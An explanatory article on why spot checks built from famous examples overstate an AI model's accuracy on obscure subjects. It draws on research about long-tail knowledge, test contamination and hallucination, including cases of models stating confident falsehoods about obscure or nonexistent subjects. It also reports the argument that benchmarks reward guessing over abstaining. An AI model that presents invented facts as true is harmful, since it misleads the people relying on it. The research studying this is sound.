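# Why checking AI systems on famous examples overstates performance on ordinary cases

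## What does a check on famous examples measure?

People often check an AI system's accuracy by asking it a few questions to which they already know the answers. This small, informal test, called a spot check, takes a few minutes and needs no special training. It usually relies on famous examples: people, places, court cases, puzzles or prompts that others have written about so often that they probably appear many times in the system's training data. In use, the system mostly receives ordinary cases, including some that almost nobody has written about. It can therefore do well on a spot check and much worse in ordinary use.

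A chamber of commerce wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about local firms and the little-known people who run them. An employee tests one by asking who the president of France is, what the US Supreme Court decided in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and what goes on four legs in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening. All three answers are right, and she approves the chatbot. She has learned that it can answer these three well-known questions, but visitors to the site will ask who owns the plumbing firm on Mill Road. How well her test predicts whether the chatbot will get that right depends on where its answers come from.

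### Where the answers come from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers build the model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for non-specialists. The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make the word that actually came next more probable. After many rounds, the model can continue almost any passage fluently. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and reward the outputs they want, which turns a program that continues text into an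 assistant.

Whatever the model has learned about *Brown v. Board of Education* is a by-product of predicting text about the case, and is stored in the same weights as its grammar. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labelled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language. How often a subject appears in the text therefore matters a good deal.

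Some subjects appear in text far more often than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, describes web text as roughly following a power law, in which a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. In the simplest such law, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the thousandth appears a thousandth as often. Famous subjects appear more often because many sources repeat the same material. Newspapers everywhere report on the president of France, then encyclopedias, textbooks and comedians use the same material, and other people quote and translate them. A local plumbing firm has a web page, a trade directory entry and perhaps one article in the local paper.

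Readers' attention is just as lopsided. In April 2019 English Wikipedia had about 5.8 million articles. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) reports that half of them drew fewer than 42 views that month, while the 1,550 most visited drew a tenth of all views. The average was 700 views, but few articles had close to that number. *Query for Architecture, Click through Military* (2018) similarly reports that the top 5.2 percent of articles accounted for 80 percent of views. Researchers usually measure a subject's popularity by counting views, links or mentions in training text. The many subjects with low counts make up the long tail.

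Popularity here means how often something appears in the text the model learned from, which can differ a lot from how well known it is among the people asking. Everyone in town knows the mayor, but the mayor may be as obscure to the model as the plumber, so an employee who included the mayor in her test might be asking a harder question than she thought. Badhe and colleagues sort the long tail by language, culture, specialist field and time, so it also includes festivals that millions celebrate but few describe online, the procedural rules of lower courts, and anything that happened after the developers collected their text.

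A model that answers from its weights alone is working closed-book. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) set out this kind of test early on and compared it to a closed-book exam, in which candidates may not look things up. The open-book equivalent is retrieval, where software fetches documents from the web or a database and the model reads them before it answers. Many chatbots now use retrieval, sometimes without making it obvious, so a tester who sees a right answer about the president may not know whether it came from the weights or a web page. Retrieval can help with questions about the plumbing firm only if there is a page to find.

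When the model lacks the answer, it can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Or it can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call these "confident, plausible falsehoods" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI gives an example close to the chamber's intended use. Its researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their co-authors, and got three different titles, all wrong. Such an answer can't be distinguished by its wording from the right answer about France. The chamber's employee asked only questions the chatbot could answer, so the employee also doesn't know whether it abstains or hallucinates when it lacks an answer.

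### Accuracy as a weighted average

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the standard way to score a model for a fixed use. Each possible question has some probability of being asked, and the model's score is the sum of the probabilities of the questions it answers correctly. The probabilities of all possible questions make up the usage distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in that use.

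Nobody can list every possible question, but one can sort them into kinds. Write pₖ for the share of use that falls in kind k, and aₖ for the model's accuracy on the questions of that kind that users ask. Then

accuracy in use = Σ pₖ aₖ

where the sign Σ means "add up over all the kinds". A spot check has its own mix of questions. If a share sₖ of its items falls in kind k, and those items are typical of their kind, then what the check estimates is Σ sₖ aₖ. Subtract one from the other and the error of the check is

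error = Σ (sₖ − pₖ) aₖ

Suppose a model's accuracy differs across famous, moderately well-known and obscure subjects. Most real questions are about obscure subjects, but most of the tester's questions are about famous ones.

| Subjects | Accuracy (aₖ) | Share of use (pₖ) | Share of spot check (sₖ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| Obscure | 60% | 60% | 5% |

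True accuracy in use is 0.10 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.60 × 60, or 69.5 percent. The spot check gives 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 60, or 91 percent, which is 21.5 points too high even though every answer was marked fairly. A deployer who believes the check expects the model to fail on about one question in eleven, but it will fail on nearly one in three, more than three times as often.

The chamber's employee asked only about famous things, so her check estimates the model's accuracy on famous questions, which is 95 percent. With the invented figures, and treating the questions as independent, the model has an 86 percent chance of getting all three famous questions right, compared with 22 percent for three obscure questions and 34 percent for three drawn at random from real use. A clean result like hers is therefore likely even though the model gets four in ten obscure questions wrong.

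The formula gives an error of zero if the test shares match the usage shares or if accuracy does not vary with fame. In the first case, every difference sₖ − pₖ is zero. A test that meets this condition, by drawing its items from the usage distribution or weighting them to match it, is a representative evaluation. In the second case, the individual differences may not be zero, but they sum to zero because both sets of shares add up to 100 percent. In the example, the differences are +70, −15 and −55 points, so if the model scored 80 percent on all three groups, the error would be 80 times zero, which is zero.

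The error is at most the share of the check allocated to the wrong groups (70 percent here) times the gap between the best and worst groups (35 points), or 24.5 points. For a model with a gap of only 5 points, the same check would be off by at most 3.5 points. How much the bias matters therefore depends mostly on the size of the gap, which has to be measured. The direction of the bias has to be measured too, because the check would understate the performance of a model that did worse on famous items.

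A model also has no single accuracy, because the figure depends on the mix of questions it gets. If the same invented model were used in a quiz app where 60 percent of questions were about famous subjects, 30 percent about middling ones and 10 percent about obscure ones, its accuracy would be 87 percent, only 4 points below the 91 percent from the spot check. Vafa and colleagues add that people decide what to use a model for partly based on what they have seen it do, so the mix of questions can itself depend on the test. In the chamber's case, the model starts getting questions about local firms because it gave three right answers about other things.

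### Selection and contamination

The abilities in the table are real. The model correctly answers 95 percent of questions about famous subjects, and will keep doing so for anyone who asks. The result is flattering because of which items were chosen, an effect called selection. The question about the president of France is a pure case of it. The model answered correctly and will do so for the next person, and the employee's only mistake is the conclusion they draw about plumbers.

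The riddle, however, is the riddle of the Sphinx, which has circulated with its answer ("a human being") since antiquity. If she asked it to test whether the chatbot can reason, she may have learned only that the chatbot can repeat a known answer. Memorization is reproducing something from training instead of working it out, and contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

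A test can be contaminated even if the training data contain no exact copies of its items. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the first, the training data include the test item word for word. At the second, they include a paraphrase of it. At the third, they include other items from the same source, as when a developer trains a model on half of a riddle book and someone tests it on the other half. At any of these levels, the model will often score higher than an otherwise similar model whose training data had no such overlap.

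A second term in the formula keeps the two effects apart. Let cₖ be the model's accuracy on the particular items the tester used, and aₖ, as before, its accuracy on the questions of that kind that users ask. The total error is then

error = Σ (sₖ − pₖ) aₖ + Σ sₖ (cₖ − aₖ)

The first sum is the effect of testing the wrong mix of kinds. The second is the effect of testing items on which the model does better than on others of their kind. Suppose, in the invented example, that the tester's famous items are so commonly used that the model gets 99 percent of them right, against 95 percent for famous subjects in general. That adds 0.80 × 4, or 3.2 points, which raises the check's result to 94.2 percent and its error to 24.7 points. Some of the second sum can still come from selection on a finer scale, if the tester asks only for presidents' names and users ask about their finance ministers. Contamination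 accounts for the part that would disappear if she replaced each item with a new, unpublished one of the same kind and difficulty.

Whether a stored answer counts against the model depends on what the question was meant to test. Asking for the president of France tests whether the model knows a fact, so a stored answer is fine, but a stored answer to the riddle lets the model skip the reasoning being tested. A question about *Brown v. Board of Education* could test either knowledge or reasoning. A stored answer is enough if the employee only wants to check that the chatbot knows what the court decided. It doesn't show that the chatbot can read a judgment and work out its holding, because the chatbot could have learned this one from thousands of textbook summaries.

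Contamination and selection also need different remedies. Writing a new riddle deals with contamination, but writing a new question about the president does not address selection. Drawing test questions from what visitors ask deals with selection, but some contamination may remain if those questions and their answers were already online when the developer collected the training text.

Adding more questions of the same kind helps with neither. If the tester in the invented example asked the model 10,000 questions and kept her 80/15/5 split, her result would almost certainly land within a point of 91 percent, but the true figure would still be 69.5 percent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.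 NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes the first as a model's performance on one fixed set of questions and the second as its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Adding questions reduces the uncertainty about generalized accuracy, but only for questions similar to those in the test. For example, another hundred questions about heads of state would give a firmer estimate for heads of state, and another hundred ancient riddles would give a firmer estimate of how many ancient riddles the model can recite.

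## How far does accuracy fall from well-known to little-known subjects?

The worked example above used an invented gap between famous and obscure subjects. To measure real gaps, researchers pick subjects of known popularity, ask a model about each one and grade the answers separately for each popularity group. Later studies borrow designs from 2022 and 2023. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested then, so the scores from those years are out of date.

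### Short factual questions

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a test called PopQA. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, a film, "director" and the director's name). They wrote a question template for each of 16 types of relation, such as "Who was the director of ...?", which gave them about 14,000 questions. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They then had ten models answer the questions without looking anything up.

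One of the largest models, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, which implies about 41 percent of the rest. A far smaller model, with 20 billion weights, got 25 percent overall and 16 percent of the questions about the least popular subjects, which implies about 29 percent of the rest. The larger model was therefore about 13 points better on the more popular subjects but only 3 points better on the least popular. A model with 6 billion weights got 15 percent of the questions about the least popular subjects, one point less than the model with 20 billion.

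Earlier studies had found that larger models answer far more factual questions correctly. Mallen and colleagues suspect that this was because the usual tests, such as Natural Questions, mostly cover popular subjects. Natural Questions consists of real queries from a search engine's log, so its skew partly reflects what people look up. That mix may be fair for judging a general search assistant, but it is a poor one for the chamber of commerce.

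Mallen and colleagues also expected that no practical increase in size would take models far into the long tail of little-known subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sorts questions into seven tiers by how large a model must be to answer them reliably. Models with under half a billion weights can name the capital of Norway. Naming the composer of the *Enigma Variations* takes between half a billion and 7 billion weights, and giving a date from the history of Eliot, a town in York County, takes between 235 billion and a trillion. No current model can reliably answer the questions in the last tier. Size does help with obscure facts, but the size needed rises steeply. The tiers are only a loose guide to fame, however, because they depend on which models succeed. The year of the Battle of Hastings, for example, is one tier above the composer of the *Enigma Variations*.

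PopQA's cut-off of 4,000 questions is arbitrary. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead groups subjects by their share of total popularity. It sorts them from most to least popular and adds up their popularity down the list. The subjects that account for the first third of the total are the head, those in the next third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. For titles in the film database IMDb, with popularity measured by users' votes, the head has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million.

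The test has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general knowledge. Each template supplies equal numbers of questions about head, torso and tail subjects, so all three groups contain the same kinds of questions. GPT-4 got 40 percent right for the head, 33 percent for the torso and 19 percent for the tail. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, got 16, 13 and 6 percent. The drop varied widely by field. On films, GPT-4 fell from 59 percent for the head to 11 percent for the tail, but on books it scored 23, 24 and 17 percent across the three groups.

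GPT-4 scored a surprisingly low 40 percent on head subjects, and only 46 percent on the most popular tenth of them. A question about a famous subject can still require an obscure fact, such as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, which GPT-4 got wrong. People doing a spot check tend to ask for the best-known fact about a well-known subject, so their results will probably look better than these scores.

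GPT-4's overall accuracy also depends on which films people ask about. Each group has a third of the total popularity, so if users asked about films in proportion to their popularity, GPT-4 would have scored roughly 42 percent, the plain average of the three film scores. If someone had used it to fill in missing entries across the whole database, it would have scored about 11 or 12 percent, because nearly everything in the database is in the tail.

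Sun and colleagues told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident, and counted those answers separately from wrong ones. GPT-4 answered 23 percent of head (well-known) questions wrongly and 16 percent of tail (little-known) ones, while its "unsure" or empty answers rose from 36 to 65 percent. Its accuracy fell because it abstained more, but when it did answer, it was wrong 37 percent of the time for the head and 46 percent for the tail. Llama 2 70B's wrong answers rose from 30 to 39 percent of all questions as subjects became more obscure. So two models whose accuracy falls by the same amount can pose quite different risks to a user.

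The fall also shows up when a question needs some reasoning about the subject. Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) found that even OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, made frequent errors on commonsense questions about obscure people, places and things. The obscure questions may have been harder, however. *CommonWhy* (2026) controls for this by building its questions about popular and obscure subjects from the same commonsense rules, so that only popularity changes. Every model it tested still did worse on the obscure half.

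### Longer answers, checked claim by claim

Users often ask for a description instead of a single fact, and a description can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to grade descriptions, in which a program splits the text into short claims, looks up each one in a reference source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. The study applied this method to biographies of 183 people, sorted into five classes from "very rare" to "very frequent".

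He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, reran the biography test on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, for a study of copyright. The checker found support for 52 percent of the model's claims overall. The researchers also mixed its output in varying proportions with that of a much smaller model. Accuracy rose in every class as the larger model's share grew, but it levelled off much lower for rare and very rare people, because Llama 3.1 70B is unreliable about them. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its method generates several biographies of one person and keeps only what enough of them agree on. For the most viewed people, almost any level of agreement gives accurate text, but for very rare people the method has to keep only what the vast majority of versions share.

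*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) went beyond biographies and asked three models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. It divided these subjects into the same thirds as *Head-to-Tail*, based on page views in 2024. The Rio Grande and the Honda CR-V are in the head, and the Pequonnock River and the Moskvitch 402 are in the tail. For Llama 3 8B, a small model, the share of claims supported fell from 58 percent for head rivers to 25 percent for tail rivers. OpenAI's GPT-5 held up better, as the table shows. The checker graded every description twice, first against the subject's own Wikipedia page and then against that page plus others from a Wikipedia search.

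| GPT-5's descriptions | Evidence for the checker | Head | Torso | Tail | Head minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Own page | 74% | 63% | 50% | 24 points |
| Rivers | Own page and search | 66% | 60% | 53% | 13 points |
| Disasters | Own page | 88% | 85% | 63% | 25 points |
| Disasters | Own page and search | 76% | 72% | 62% | 14 points |
| Car models | Own page | 77% | 72% | 63% | 14 points |
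| Car models | Own page and search | 67% | 64% | 59% | 8 points |

The extra evidence cuts the gap roughly in half, mostly by lowering scores for the head. Those subjects' own pages were already good evidence, and the extra pages seem to have made the checker less accurate. Tail scores rose slightly for rivers, which may be because their short Wikipedia pages left out some true claims, but fell for disasters and cars. The larger gaps found without the extra evidence are therefore probably closer to the truth, though the checker is a small model that also makes mistakes.

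Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the descriptions with those in Wikidata, which avoids the problem of missing evidence. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, was off by an average of 2.5 percent for head rivers and 80 percent for tail rivers. GPT-5 showed a much weaker trend, with average errors of 10 percent for the head, 4 percent for the torso and 17 percent for the tail. Wikidata is sometimes wrong too. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

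### When the model can say less

A description can also go wrong by leaving things out. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (2026, *Beyond Questions*) asked models to list every fact they could about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. Most Wikipedia articles draw few readers, so a random draw gives mainly little-known subjects. They scored the lists on precision, the share of listed facts that reference texts support, and recall, the share of facts in the reference texts that the model listed.

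OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a precision of 84 percent but a recall of only 26 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall of the 20 models, 35 percent, but reference texts supported only 64 percent of what it listed. These averages show that the models' main shortcoming on such subjects was leaving things out, but not how far either score falls as subjects become less well known.

GPT-5.4's precision is well above the 50 to 63 percent that GPT-5 scored when describing tail rivers, disasters and cars. The instructions may be part of the reason. Giordano and Razniewski let their models return a short or empty list, and told them to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. GPT-5, by contrast, made nearly as many claims about obscure subjects as about famous ones (27 per tail river against 30 per head river, and 25 per disaster in both groups).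 The two studies used different models, subjects and checkers, so this is only a plausible explanation.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) points the same way. It examines a large database built by asking GPT-4.1 for facts about one subject, then about the subjects named in its answers, and so on. Fewer subjects had a Wikidata entry the further they were from the starting point, but accuracy, about 75 percent overall, did not fall with distance. The model could answer with any facts about a subject, so it could give ones it had learned, whereas someone who asks who owns the plumbing firm on Mill Road needs that specific fact.

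Users also cannot count on a model to return nothing when it has no information about a subject. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned claims for 22 of them, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for 91. But GPT-5.4 also returned nothing for 32 out of 100 real people, possibly because its safety training discourages answers about individuals. Either error would be a problem in a chatbot meant to answer questions about local business owners.

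### How much of the gap comes from the test?

All of these results depend on a measure of popularity, and the available measures disagree. Page views count readers, but a model's accuracy depends on how much text there is about a subject. Graciotti, Piano and colleagues (2025), in *KE-MHISTO*, point out that Mozart's Wikipedia page might get more views than Google's, since people looking for Google have more useful pages to visit. Popularity also varies by language. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views had a correlation of about 0.6 for rivers and cars (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.16 for disasters, so a disaster that few English readers look up may be famous in China.

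Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but developers rarely publish that text, and mentions are hard to count accurately even when it is available. A search for a name misses passages that use another name and picks up passages about other subjects with the same name. *LMEnt* (2025) compares such searches with a method that first identifies which subject each passage refers to. For moderately popular subjects, the second method found at least 20 more correct passages in 40 percent of cases. Min and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using either a person's page views or their number of mentions in Wikipedia, whichever was larger. Random errors in measuring popularity put some famous subjects in the obscure group and some obscure ones in the famous group, which makes the measured accuracy gap smaller than the real one.

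Correct guesses also shrink the measured gap between well-known and little-known subjects. In PopQA, accuracy on questions about who directed a film rose clearly with the film's popularity, but accuracy on questions about which country a place is in was high at every level of popularity. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in the names. A model with no other information about a village can often infer from the spelling of its name that it is in Poland. Similarly, a model that always answers "red" when asked for a colour will sometimes be right. These answers count as correct, and a user may be happy with them, but they are weak evidence that the model could name the village's mayor.

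Shared names, by contrast, can make the fall in accuracy look larger than it is. Obscure subjects are more likely to have a namesake, and a question that gives only the name may have several right answers when the grader accepts only one. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that between 8 and 30 percent of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar tests use a name that belongs to more than one subject. When they rewrote the questions to make clear which subject was meant, accuracy improved by up to 24.7 percent.

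As a rough calculation, suppose that 30 percent of PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions were ambiguous and that davinci-003 got all of them wrong. It would then have got 27 percent of the clear questions right, compared with about 41 percent for the more popular subjects. Even on these extreme assumptions, shared names account for only 8 of the 22 points in the older gap.

Systems with retrieval gained significantly more from the rewritten questions than models without it, presumably because a search for an ambiguous name often returns a page about something else with that name. Xion and colleagues found that these systems reached high accuracy when given exactly the right information, and that fetching more documents did not help by itself. Much of the remaining difficulty for systems with retrieval is therefore finding the right page and ignoring the others. A model without retrieval can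 still get a clearly worded question wrong. *Head-to-Tail* asks who wrote *Choke*, "published in 1996". The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose better-known novel of the same name came out in 2001.

Questions in tests built from real documents may be harder as well as more obscure, which makes the effect of obscurity difficult to isolate. Graciotti and colleagues had students write 567 English questions about people and things mentioned in nineteenth-century music magazines. Llama 3.3 70B, working closed-book, got 32 percent fully right and another 22 percent partly right. It and the other models did better on the more popular subjects. But 57 percent of the English questions that every model got wrong required working out what was true at a particular time, such as which conservatory François-Joseph Fétis taught at in 1821. Such a question would be demanding even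 about a famous musician, so obscurity alone can't explain the low score. PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* isolate popularity better because they keep their questions uniform, but those questions sound less like ones a person would ask.

Most of these tests leave out the most obscure subjects, because a subject without a Wikipedia page has no page views to count and often no reference text to check answers against. Braslavski and colleagues dropped subjects with very short pages for this reason. In the English magazines that Graciotti and colleagues used, about 30 percent of the names had no Wikidata entry. The share was 55 percent for women and 27 percent for men.

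In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles on subjects that came up in its own earlier articles. In a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 433 had no Wikipedia page. For the subjects with a page, a check against Wikipedia found 68 percent of the claims true and 1 percent false, and could not settle 30 percent. Web searches turned up usable evidence for 311 of the 433 subjects without a page. For those 311, 58 percent of the claims were true, fewer than 1 percent were false, and 42 percent could not be settled. The chamber's plumbing firm resembles these subjects, in that even a careful tester may struggle to find out whether the model is right about it.

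## Why do models answer better about famous subjects?

Models answer better about famous subjects partly because their training text repeats facts about those subjects more often. It may state a famous poet's birthplace thousands of times and a local plumber's once or never. A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can count the mentions.

### Repetition in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from two standard tests and counted the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this, they used a program to identify which person, place or thing each name referred to in 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is rough. In a sample of the documents that the researchers read,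 a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

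The number of documents mentioning the subject, such as Dante, predicted accuracy less well than the number mentioning both the subject and the answer. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with mentions of the subject. This probably explains why GPT-4 could fail to identify the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The college is famous, but few documents name its sister college.

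Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models given the right paragraph.

The researchers also ran an experiment to test the effect of repetition. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text, chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of the collection. Then they trained a second model on what was left. It did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did about the same on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too. The second model also had 30 percent less training, which made it slightly worse in general, but that would not explain why the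 drop was concentrated on the well-documented questions. The experiment is good evidence that having many relevant documents in the training text causes a model to answer correctly.

Badhe and colleagues describe how this happens during training. Each time a fact appears in the text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to reproduce it, and later adjustments for unrelated text can undo the change. A common fact soon appears again, but a rare one may not. *LMEnt* provides a correlational check using small models trained on Wikipedia text in which every mention of every subject was labelled. The largest model, with a billion weights, answered 7 percent of PopQA's questions correctly overall, but 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. During training, the models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones,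 so the effect of repetition is not simply cumulative.

### How much scale would the long tail need?

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people who could read the source text. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵.) They expected that collecting more text would help little, because the large collections they compared covered much the same facts with much the same frequency.

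Later work supports the link with size but casts doubt on the forecast. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights and found that accuracy still rose roughly with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not recall a significantly larger share of the facts tested than older models of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning.

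The straight line, however, averages over questions that vary widely in obscurity. For questions of similar obscurity, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, staying low at first, then climbing quickly, then leveling off. If the BLOOM models were still near the bottom of the curve for rare facts, extending a straight line through their scores would overstate the model size needed to reach the top.

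Newer models recall more about obscure subjects. In May 2024, GPT-4o invented challenge names when asked about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 could list real challenges from several years of the contest. But even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had been cited only 10 to 50 times.

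Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and repetition in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50, and scored how accurate the references were on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted the formula to the 16 models whose size was known and whose design was simplest:

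quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of weights, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Size and topic together accounted for 60 percent of the variation in quality. In the steep middle part of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to the score, so a topic with a million works would score about 0.32 higher than one with a hundred. These are correlations, and the number of published works is only a stand-in for how often the training text covers a topic.

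The curve is flat at both ends, so extra repetition makes little difference once a model is nearly always right. Large and medium-sized models both tend to reach that point on questions about very famous subjects. The chamber's employee could therefore test two models on famous subjects, see both get everything right, and choose the one that does much worse on local firms.

### Facts that appear only once

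Repetition in the training data explains why a model can give Einstein's birthday, but not why it gives a date for someone whose birthday isn't in that data. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates when OpenAI researchers asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though they had told it to answer only if it knew.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier argued, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), that ordinary pre-training leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a pattern in other facts. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help you work out another person's.

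Suppose the training text contains ten statements of a birthday. Eight give Einstein's, and the other two give the birthdays of two other people. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements, here 2/10, or 20 percent. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it is a singleton, and so that the remaining nine don't contain the birthday it gives. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays have not yet come up.

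A model trained to imitate this source will state birthdays for people whose birthdays are missing from its training text about as often as the source does. It has no information about these birthdays, so each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Even a model that remembered everything it had read would make these errors, because the facts were never in its training text. Singletons, the facts that appear there exactly once, are used only to estimate how many facts are missing.

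OpenAI's 2025 paper extends the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. To calculate it, one takes the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compares how often they occur in the model's output with how often they occur in the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

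If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are the only mention of that birthday, the singleton rate is 20 percent. Subtracting the second term (about half a point) and the third (about 1.5 points) gives a minimum error rate of 18 percent if δ is zero. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8 percent.

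The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that each answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Einstein accounts for a large share of those questions, so users who ask more often about obscure people should expect more errors than the formula gives. A tester who asks only about people like Einstein will see almost none of these errors, however high the singleton rate is.

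A model can avoid errors by abstaining, because the theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response. A model that always gives this response makes no errors. It also abstains far more often than its training text does, which makes δ large and reduces the guaranteed minimum error rate to zero. The bound therefore applies to a model that answers as its training text would, and post-training can teach a model to abstain instead.

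OpenAI's researchers argue that common tests discourage developers from training models to admit when they don't know an answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

The argument is mainly theoretical, but it has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Real facts are often less arbitrary than birthdays, so a model can get some of them right without having seen them,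 as with the village whose name suggests that it is in Poland.

### Recognizing a name

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in small open models from Google and Meta. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

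Across all four types of subject, some components were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" component responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the matching "known" component responded to Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

The researchers then changed these components. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the model declined to answer almost every time, and when they removed it, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" component led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. This is causal evidence, although the changes were large compared with the model's normal activity and had weaker effects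 in the bigger models tested. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which extends this work to Polish, reports that such changes can stop a model from declining as easily as they can make it decline.

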